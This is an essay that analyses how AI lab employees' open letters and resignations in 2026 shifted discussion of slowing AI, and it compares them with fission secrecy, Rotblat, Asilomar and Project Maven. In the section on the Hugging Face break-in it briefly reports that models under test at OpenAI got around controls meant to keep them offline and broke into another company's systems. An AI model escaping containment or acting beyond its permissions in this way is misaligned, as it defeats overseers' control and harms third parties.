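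Centola and colleagues warned that 25% is not a universal figure. Earlier theories and studies had suggested figures from 10% to 40%, and the team's own model gives a higher one when people remember more of their past encounters. The experiment had only ten groups, and their members had no reason to prefer one name to another except to match their partners.

The experiment is therefore a good guide to only some parts of the AI dispute. Whether employees can say in public that their work could kill everyone is largely a matter of convention. An employee who expects colleagues to think her hysterical keeps quiet, but once enough of them speak, staying silent may seem odd. By contrast, a company might still gain by developing faster if all its rivals slowed down, as in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas nobody in the experiment could gain by using a name that others had abandoned. A committed minority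 would therefore probably change what people say more easily than how fast they build.

### How a public act creates common knowledge

People often keep quiet because they misjudge what others think. Suppose 15 of the 20 researchers in an office privately believe that their company should delay its next model. Each would say so at a meeting if she expected at least ten others to support her, but each guesses that only four or five agree. All 15 keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they are content with the schedule.

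Now suppose somebody surveys the researchers and emails each of them the result separately. They all learn that 15 people agree, but none knows whether anyone else received the email, so speaking up still seems risky. If the manager instead reads out the result to all 20, each hears it and can see the others hearing it, so it becomes common knowledge. The researchers may then start to speak up, even though none has changed her mind about the model or become braver.

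A public resignation can work in the same way, and it is more convincing than a remark over lunch because the person resigning gives up her job. But it shows only what she believes. Her colleagues should take it as evidence about the danger only if she knows something they don't or has thought about it more carefully. If ten people then announce that they are frightened because she is, they haven't provided ten independent pieces of evidence.

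People learn less from a signature than from a resignation because the signer gives up less, but a long list of signatures also shows how many people agree. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing an open letter in July 2026. Gold quotes him in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* as saying that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

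### From the Hugging Face break-in to Coxon's resignation

In the week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into Hugging Face's computer systems. According to The Irish Times, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly.

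The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, and Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people could understand or control it. They added that every company and country was under strong pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

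The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down at that point. Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the letter, thought this was why so many people could sign, since an employee could agree that the world should have a way to slow down without thinking it was time to use it. Some coverage missed this distinction. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) said the signatories wanted companies to slow down until people could be sure of controlling the models. Common knowledge can form around a simplified version of a message, and here the simplified version was a stronger demand than the signatories had made.

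According to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Many other employees were more cautious and signed anonymously. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Anonymous signatures help show how many people agree, but a nervous employee can't learn from them whether anyone on her own team does.

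Mowshowitz also quotes Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff who had signed by that evening, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. It was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, or about 4% overall. These shares are far below the 25% in Centola's experiment, but the comparison is loose because the totals include people who have nothing to do with research, and the signatories had not committed to doing anything further.

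The published list did not set off a rush of new signatures either. It had 1,134 on 28 July and 1,376 by 12 August, so more than four-fifths of those people signed before most of the public had heard of the letter. Organisers collect as many signatures as they can before they publish, and a signature may have less value once the news has passed. Still, if thousands of employees had been waiting only to see that others agreed, the number should have grown faster.

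On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for three years at OpenAI and about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

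Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within about a day that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His reply may have done more than the resignation to make such views acceptable. People can dismiss someone who resigns as disgruntled or misinformed, but Hubinger still had his job and was responsible for the work he was criticising.

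Others spoke out within days. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for AI companies to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. In a group chat at Anthropic, one employee wrote that Coxon had only said "what we've all been saying", and another that "Jacob took the group chat public". Coxon's views were evidently already common knowledge in that chat. His resignation made them known to people outside it, including employees of rival companies, who could now see that Anthropic's staff shared their fears. Connor Leahy, whose organisation ControlAI lobbies for regulation, called it "a bit of a dam break" and said people had long kept quiet because they feared seeming too alarmist.

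### Talk, policy and pace

The clearest change was in how people talked. Before September, employees rarely said publicly that their company might kill everyone. Within a week, several people at competing companies had said it under their own names, and they still had their jobs. In the same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

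Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reports that on 13 November Coxon drew attention to a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors and called for development of the most advanced models to pause the following year. On 19 November, around the time of Anthropic's record stock market debut, he joined protesters outside its headquarters. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* recounts that by 25 November more than two dozen people familiar with Anthropic and OpenAI had told Axios that researchers and executives there were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Employees were now willing to describe a previously private disagreement to reporters, though sometimes anonymously.

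Policy changed less. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who disagree on most issues, both called for investigations. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called the week's events a wake-up call and wanted a new agency to regulate AI. The White House accord later in September set no limit on speed, and it's hard to know whether the resignation contributed much to it, since the companies had been asking for government help since July.

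The evidence of a change in pace is weaker still. Altman's offer to slow down depended on his rivals, and publishing an essay doesn't stop a training run. In early December, Amodei announced several measures to slow work on Anthropic's next model for safety reasons, according to *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家. If the company carries them out, they will address its staff's worries more directly than anything it said in September. But the measures came almost three months after Coxon left, and an announcement doesn't show how much the company will actually delay its work.

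The chart that alarmed Coxon suggests progress was still speeding up in the autumn. It shows how much further a given amount of computing power goes in pretraining, from July 2024 to October 2026, and the line gets steeper even on a scale where each mark represents a tenfold increase. But the vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the points as approximate and purely illustrative. Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dismissed the chart as empty, while a former Anthropic employee thought the footnote was ordinary legal wording and that people should take the chart seriously. The chart is too vague to prove that the pace hadn't changed, but Anthropic was not telling investors to expect a slowdown.

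Coxon seems to have concluded that resignations won't be enough. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) quotes him saying that "the only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action". He could still have been right to resign if his resignation helped bring about political action.

### Had the break-in already changed people's minds?

All this might have happened without Coxon. By the end of July, OpenAI's models had broken into another company, employees at three companies had met to discuss the danger, and more than a thousand people had signed the letter. On the day the letter came out, Altman had also suggested in a podcast that companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Coxon was partly responding to the same events. He told Wired that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had helped prompt him to speak out,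 although he stressed that the problem was broader (Hall, 2026, *AI researcher Jacob Coxon quit, fearing extinction*).

The timing is the best evidence that Coxon made a difference. The letter had been public for six weeks, but Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch all spoke within four days of his resignation. Hubinger was answering Coxon directly, and employees in the group chats mentioned him by name. It would be a strange coincidence if they had all been about to speak anyway. The evidence is weaker for Amodei's 3,800-word essay, which he could have begun before Coxon resigned. It is weaker still for Altman's offer, which resembled what Altman had said in July.

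These explanations can all be true. The break-in may have lowered people's thresholds by making the danger vivid, and the letter showed them that many others were worried. Coxon then went further than the letter had, and people who had been unwilling to go first were willing to follow him. Without any one of the three, the response might have been much smaller, so each can have made a large difference without deserving all the credit, as with the 5,050 rioters.

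But if so many people were ready, someone else might soon have resigned with a similar message. If that had happened two months later, Coxon's contribution would be two months of more open discussion, which is valuable if the danger is near but much less than the whole change in opinion. Nobody can measure how long the delay would have been. Coxon probably changed when people spoke and how bluntly, but his effect on policy and the pace of development is unclear.

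People also drew different lessons from the same events. The break-in persuaded many people that something was wrong, but not that the answer was to slow down. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Scientific American that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. His company and Anthropic were among more than 100 organisations that signed a letter from OpenAI in August calling for collective action on cyberdefence.

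### Departures with other results

Seven months before Coxon, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had led the Safeguards Research team. In a letter he posted on 9 February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same week, Zoë Hitzig announced in the New York Times that she was leaving OpenAI because of its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Both departures received press coverage, including Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but neither seems to have led senior colleagues to agree publicly, as Hubinger later agreed with Coxon.

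Sharma held a more senior post than Coxon, so seniority doesn't explain the difference. Sharma did not say exactly why he was leaving, so it was hard for colleagues to know what they would be agreeing with. Hitzig was specific, but her complaint concerned one company's business model. Coxon accused two companies of posing a danger that many of their employees already believed in, and he did so after an incident that everyone in the field had heard about. February may simply have been too early. Sharma and Hitzig may also have made the next resignation slightly easier, but that effect would be almost impossible to detect.

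Daniel Kokotajlo helped bring about a more concrete change at OpenAI. When he left the company in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox that May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their vested shares and released them from the promise. Her reporting and the public anger that followed also mattered. But he had chosen a demand that OpenAI could meet by itself. Dropping the agreements caused the company some embarrassment but did not slow its work, so it had no reason to wait for its rivals to do the same.

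His success may also have lowered other people's thresholds, because former employees who keep their shares have less to lose by criticising the company. But it didn't remove every restriction on people who leave AI companies. Coxon still has a confidentiality agreement, and he said in November he wouldn't break it, although he wished he could discuss the absolute figures behind Anthropic's chart.

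Shaya Zarkesh's departure from Anthropic shows how little effect a quiet exit may have on others. He joined in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left at about the same time as Coxon. He didn't explain his departure publicly for almost three months, so during that time it could hardly have influenced anyone who didn't know him. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explained on 26 November that he had left partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He had worried that the company seemed so reluctant to make any decision that might cause it to fall behind. He says recent events made him feel compelled to speak.

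Zarkesh also doubts that Anthropic can lead by example. Amodei has long argued that safety advances at a leading company spread to the others. According to IT之家, Zarkesh answers that this works badly when the company has already alienated the people it hopes to influence, and he urges Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more. Zarkesh's own opinion of OpenAI softened after he left Anthropic and talked to hundreds of people outside it. The same applies to individuals, since employees who think a colleague despises them for staying are unlikely to follow her when she leaves.

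A person's later conduct can also weaken their example. Coxon gave up some of his Anthropic shares by leaving early, but he kept his OpenAI shares. He called them "blood money" at Stanford University on 9 November and said he was keeping them because he liked money. People ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised to donate the full value of those shares to AI safety organisations. Some people had taken his resignation seriously because it was costly, so they had reason to care how much he had really given up, even though that doesn't affect whether his warning is true.

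### The departures nobody remembers

These examples probably make individual acts look more influential than they are, because people remember the ones that worked. Suppose 100 people leave AI companies on principle and two of them set off a public response. If journalists write about those two and three others, readers will see a success rate of 40% when the true rate is 2%. Even Sharma and Hitzig, whose effects were hard to see, were prominent enough for newspapers to cover. Nobody has a list of the engineers who left without explanation, turned down a recruiter, or wrote a farewell message that only their team read.

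Researchers can also underestimate a departure's effect. A manager who loses three good people may quietly give the rest more time for testing, and an employee who reads a colleague's farewell message may remember it a year later when deciding whether to approve a release. Researchers could learn more by following everyone who left a company in a given year, including those whose departures seemed to change nothing, and by asking those who stayed what they had known at the time. Until somebody does this, Coxon is not a sound basis for predicting what will happen to a researcher who resigns.

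## What happened when scientists and engineers held back before

Unlike the recent departures from AI companies, older cases of restraint have known outcomes. Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret in 1939, and one physicist left the atomic bomb project in 1944. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, and Google's staff pushed the company to give up a military contract in 2018. Only the biologists persuaded their whole field to stop, for about seven months.

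### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered fission. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists should share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

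News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. A neutron could split a uranium nucleus, and if each split released more than one new neutron, the process might keep itself going in a reactor or a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep this work secret. Fermi said "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

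In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was working on fission in Paris. He said that physicists in New York might agree to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his fission experiments but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

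The Columbia group had found the same thing, and German troops had just marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority, and the group asked the main American physics journal to delay its papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts.

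Szilard's plan addressed free-riding by making access to the manuscripts a selective incentive to join. He argued that a laboratory that went on publishing would give everyone its results and see nobody else's. Two leading British physicists promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers.

Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues thought nuclear power was much closer than nuclear weapons. They needed money to develop it, and that money might go to whoever published first. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a message from Fermi or Bohr would have seemed more plausible. An American news service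 had also wrongly reported that a group in Washington had announced the French team's discovery. In his first cable, Joliot-Curie called the plan "very reasonable" but too late, and in his second he said he would publish.

In April the journal *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the article made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support research. One group's refusal had defeated the plan, as with a weakest-link good. The French had never promised to hold back. They doubted that the others would, and in an assurance game that doubt is reason enough not to cooperate.

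Secrecy began about a year later. Laboratories in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but American ones carried on. When Szilard asked a US government committee for help, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and talked a graduate student into withholding his thesis. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a colleague measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was a candidate. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilard's side.

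In June two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium, an element that can fuel a bomb, because they had not seen the connection with weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. Within weeks the committee controlled what anybody in America could publish on the subject. Breit expected the journals to print the papers eventually with their original dates, so that their authors would still get credit.

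The physicists had rejected much the same idea a year earlier. By the summer of 1940 France was falling, and one leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the plan only six months earlier. Breit's task was also easier because a few editors controlled publication, so he did not have to win over every laboratory separately.

### Did secrecy mislead Germany?

Weart suggests that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published his carbon measurement. German physicists made their own measurement, got too high a figure and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons, and never had enough of it. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives a similar account, in which an error by Walther Bothe left Germany dependent on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply.

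Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the German reports and reached a different conclusion. Physicists use millibarns to measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. One of Bothe's colleagues had calculated that carbon could work in a reactor only if it absorbed no more than 7.8 millibarns. In January 1941 Bothe tested the purest graphite that German industry made in large quantities and got 9.2. He estimated pure carbon at 7.5, give or take 1. Modern data put his graphite at about 7.7 and pure carbon at about 3.2.

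So the graphite really was poor, because its impurities, mainly boron, absorbed nearly five times as many neutrons as those in the graphite that later worked in Chicago. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within a few months. The army knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Graphite is made from coke, which Germany also badly needed for steel. The Americans succeeded largely because a company in Pennsylvania had found unusually pure coke at a nearby oil company.

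Fermi's secret figure was 3.0, which the German physicist Werner Heisenberg had already predicted from theory. Publishing it might have made Bothe suspect his graphite sooner, while the army was still interested enough to look for a better supply. But Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had ended in January 1940, a few months before Fermi's measurement. Park and colleagues leave little reason to think that secrecy stopped a German reactor, though they have not proved that it made no difference. Secrecy also kept the result from Szilard's friends, and Weart notes that physicists in Britain went on treating carbon as an unlikely choice.

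### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team. He wanted the Allies to have an atomic bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled his shock when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were allies at the time, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, so Rotblat asked to leave.

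Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he wondered why they stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, which they wanted to settle before they argued about how to use it. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

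When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but agents had made up conversations for the file, and he could prove they had not happened on the dates given. The chief admitted that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

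In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. His departure had no known effect on the American bomb. The project employed more than 100,000 people and tested a bomb in July 1945, and its bombs destroyed two Japanese cities in August. Like George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's story, Rotblat could refuse to do the work himself but could not stop it.

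Rotblat's case is poor evidence that one person's refusal persuades nobody, though people sometimes cite it for that. Security officers kept his refusal secret. He seemed to be leaving because he was worried about his wife, so even a colleague who was ready to leave as soon as one other person did would not have followed him.

Rotblat's influence came later. He moved into medical physics and helped set up an association of British atomic scientists, which sent an exhibition on nuclear energy around the country by train. He and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded the Pugwash Conferences, which first met in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The conferences gave scientists a way to discuss arms control when their governments were barely talking, although nobody can say exactly how much they contributed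 to later treaties.

Leaving early probably made Rotblat a more convincing campaigner, but he could have campaigned without doing so. At Pugwash he met former colleagues who had stayed until the bomb was finished and were now as worried as he was. Rotblat himself wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

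In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join genes from a bacterium to a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, heard about it from one of Berg's students and phoned him. Most laboratories used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the altered genes could get into *E. coli* and spread. Pollack called such work a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Berg could not be sure that his staff were safe, so he put off the next stage of the research.

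Two years later other biologists put new genes into *E. coli*, and the genes functioned there. Researchers could now combine DNA from almost any two organisms, and some of them asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee.

The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had assessed the dangers better or found ways to contain them. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical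 research, to consider drawing up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its concern was based on potential dangers, since there was little data on actual ones.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and was attended by about 150 scientists as well as lawyers and journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should resume under strict rules. The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the guidelines matched precautions to danger. The least dangerous experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while the most dangerous needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. For some work, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened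 that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) says that everybody observed the pause, even though many scientists resented it. He organised the pause, so his account is not independent evidence, and nobody inspected laboratories to check. But there is no well-known breach, and there are good reasons why the pause would have held.

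The field was small, and its leaders knew each other. The committee included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose own experiments had caused the alarm, so its members were accepting the same limits they asked of others. Biologists had to postpone only two types of experiment, for a few months, and a meeting was already expected. An academic biologist had little to gain by cheating, because she would have had to publish the result to get credit, which would have exposed her. Once the guidelines were in force, the NIH, which funded most of this research, could also withhold money from anyone who ignored them. These biologists came much closer to meeting Elinor Ostrom's conditions than AI companies do.

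Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says the scientists at Asilomar accepted rules of their own partly out of self-interest, because they feared that the government would impose harsher ones. Politicians, scientists and residents fought over the research for about five more years after the meeting. Congress never passed a law on it, though a few places, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted their own rules. The NIH guidelines were compulsory only for people who took public money, so private companies could choose whether to follow them.

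### What Asilomar left out

Many critics complain that the biologists asked only how to do the experiments safely. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. An article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) says that the meeting succeeded only because its agenda was so narrow, and that scientists are too self-interested to settle wider questions alone. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) reports that the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy thinks the meeting may even have made it harder for scientists to consider the concerns of people around the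 world.

Berg answers that those questions were still far in the future, and that three days were barely enough to discuss immediate dangers to health. This is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but a less convincing reason to treat Asilomar as a model for every new technology, as many scientists have since done. Berg himself thinks the same method would fail on issues where people have a lot of money at stake or deep moral disagreements.

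Weapons were a more immediate problem than the organisers realised. Cobb says that the Soviet Union had recently started a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Any claim that everyone observed the pause can therefore cover only scientists whose work the others could see.

Cobb also reports that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves might have looked like a way to get rich. A few years later, biotechnology companies were competing to sell the results, and a pause would have cost much more.

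The danger also turned out to be small. By 2004, Berg writes, scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. Those who had called the pause unnecessary can say they were right about the risk, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and the scientists gave up only a few months to find out more. The NIH relaxed its rules as the evidence came in.

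### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to use AI to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. In early 2018 Google employees discovered that their company was working on it. Managers said the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for attacking anyone. About 4,000 of roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google stay out of "the business of war". They wanted the company to cancel the contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned.

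In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. The pledge was narrower than the employees had asked for, because it let Google keep working for the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

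Less than 5% of the workforce signed, but the signers had several advantages. They made a specific demand that Google could meet alone. Google needed to keep its AI researchers, who could easily find other jobs. The contract was also small. Managers put it at $9 million, and even the $250 million a year that internal emails suggested it could reach was only about 0.2% of Google's revenue. Later in 2018, Google also declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

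After Google withdrew from Maven, the Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, a data company that works closely with the armed forces, took a leading part in the project, and Amazon, Microsoft and the arms start-up Anduril also worked on it. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract for the system to about $1.3 billion. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the project but didn't stop it, and some of the companies that replaced Google were keener on military work than it had been.

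Google's pledge lasted until February 2025, when the company rewrote its principles and removed the promise about weapons. Two senior executives explained the change by saying that there was a global competition to lead in AI, that democracies should win it, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google could drop the pledge without anyone's permission because no one outside the company had agreed to it. The employees had changed one company's policy for almost seven years, but binding its rivals or future managers would have required a law or an industry agreement.

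### Comparing the four cases

| | Fission secrecy | Rotblat | Recombinant DNA | Project Maven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A handful of leading laboratories | One scientist in a project of more than 100,000 people | A small field with leaders who knew each other | One company, with several willing rivals |
| Could others see cheating? | Yes, but only after a paper had revealed the secret | No. The whole project was secret, and so was his reason for leaving | Mostly, because biologists wanted to publish. Not in secret weapons laboratories | Partly. Staff exposed Google's role, but much military work is secret |
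| Cost of waiting | Loss of credit and funding, until Breit's plan protected authors | His job, and suspicion of spying | A few months' delay to two types of experiment | A small contract at first, then larger ones |
| Formal rules | Editors' agreement in 1940, then wartime secrecy | None | NIH guidelines in 1976 | Only Google's own principles |
| Did it last? | Not in 1939. Yes from 1940 | For him, yes | Yes, until rules replaced it | Until 2025 at Google, never elsewhere |

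Restraint lasted longest where participants lost little by waiting and someone else could soon enforce a rule. That fits the view that appeals to conscience work best as a short-term measure until common rules are in place. But the recombinant DNA case had all the advantages at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Four conditions, each either favourable or unfavourable, can combine in 16 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of those combinations.

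As with resignations from AI companies, people mostly remember the dramatic cases. Time's *Doomsday* compared the biologists' pause with the physicists' attempt of 1939, and writers on AI still cite the same few cases. Other cases could give a different impression. In 2012 flu researchers paused experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They meant the pause to be short, but that autumn they were still waiting, with no end date (Falkow, 2012, *The Lessons of Asilomar and the H5N1 “Affair”*). They resumed the following year.

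These cases also cannot show what would have happened without the restraint. In the graphite story, a later check of how much boron was in the graphite cast doubt on what had looked like a clear example of secrecy changing history.

### How AI compares

Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing their research, but he never tried to stop the research itself. He wanted to keep the results from Germany while his own side got ahead, and he helped start the American bomb programme. His campaign is therefore a better precedent for Scott Alexander's Plan C, in which careful companies race ahead of careless ones, than for a pause. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and this doesn't slow their development of new models. Szilard's failure to persuade the French is more relevant to people who want a slowdown. The French might have listened to Fermi, but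 the proposal came from two little-known refugees, which is a good reason to want chief scientists to sign open letters.

Rotblat joined the bomb project for a reason that could stop being true, and he left when it did. Many people work at AI companies for a similar reason, that somebody less careful will develop the technology first if they don't. They could ask themselves now what evidence would show that this was no longer true, since Rotblat's colleagues found new reasons to stay when their first one disappeared. An AI researcher who leaves today may have to keep her employer's secrets, but unlike Rotblat, she can usually say publicly why she is leaving.

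Like recombinant DNA research, AI development has only a few leading organisations, whose researchers know each other. A narrow agreement, such as one not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor, would be much like the pause on two types of experiment that Berg's letter called for. But the biologists shared a funder, the NIH, while AI companies rely on private investors. The closest thing AI companies have to a shared funder may be the few firms that supply advanced chips and computing power, and those firms profit from faster development. An AI company can also secretly use a forbidden model to speed up its own research, whereas a biologist had to publish to benefit from an experiment.

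The timing is also different, because Berg's committee acted before anyone was making money from the technique. Cobb argues that people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and that it is already too late to do much to restrict AI. He may be too pessimistic, since governments have regulated drugs and cars long after companies began to sell them, though they did it with laws and after many people had been hurt. His advice is easier to follow for "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might cause infections that no living thing could resist. Dozens of leading scientists have warned against creating them, and no company yet depends on selling them.

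Project Maven is the closest of the four cases to the current dispute, because it involved the same industry and some of the same companies. How far it applies to that dispute depends on what employees are refusing to build. The Pentagon could easily replace Google because many firms could write software to recognise a truck in drone footage. Only a few firms can train a frontier model, so if staff at all of them refused the same project, a customer might have nowhere else to go for some time. Google's employees had no agreement with staff at Palantir or Amazon to refuse the work together, and many people at Palantir had joined because they wanted to work for the military.

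## Does one company's restraint survive competition?

Google kept its pledge on weapons for almost seven years, then dropped it and cited global competition. A company that slows down for safety faces the same pressure. Its chief executive has far more power than any one researcher, because she can get thousands of people to stop working on a model. But rivals can exploit the delay, and investors can object to it.

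### What a slower company loses and gains

Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Each loss tends to cause the others, since a company with less money can buy less computing power, and researchers like to work on the strongest models. A week's delay may also set a company back further than it used to. OpenAI says its AI agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

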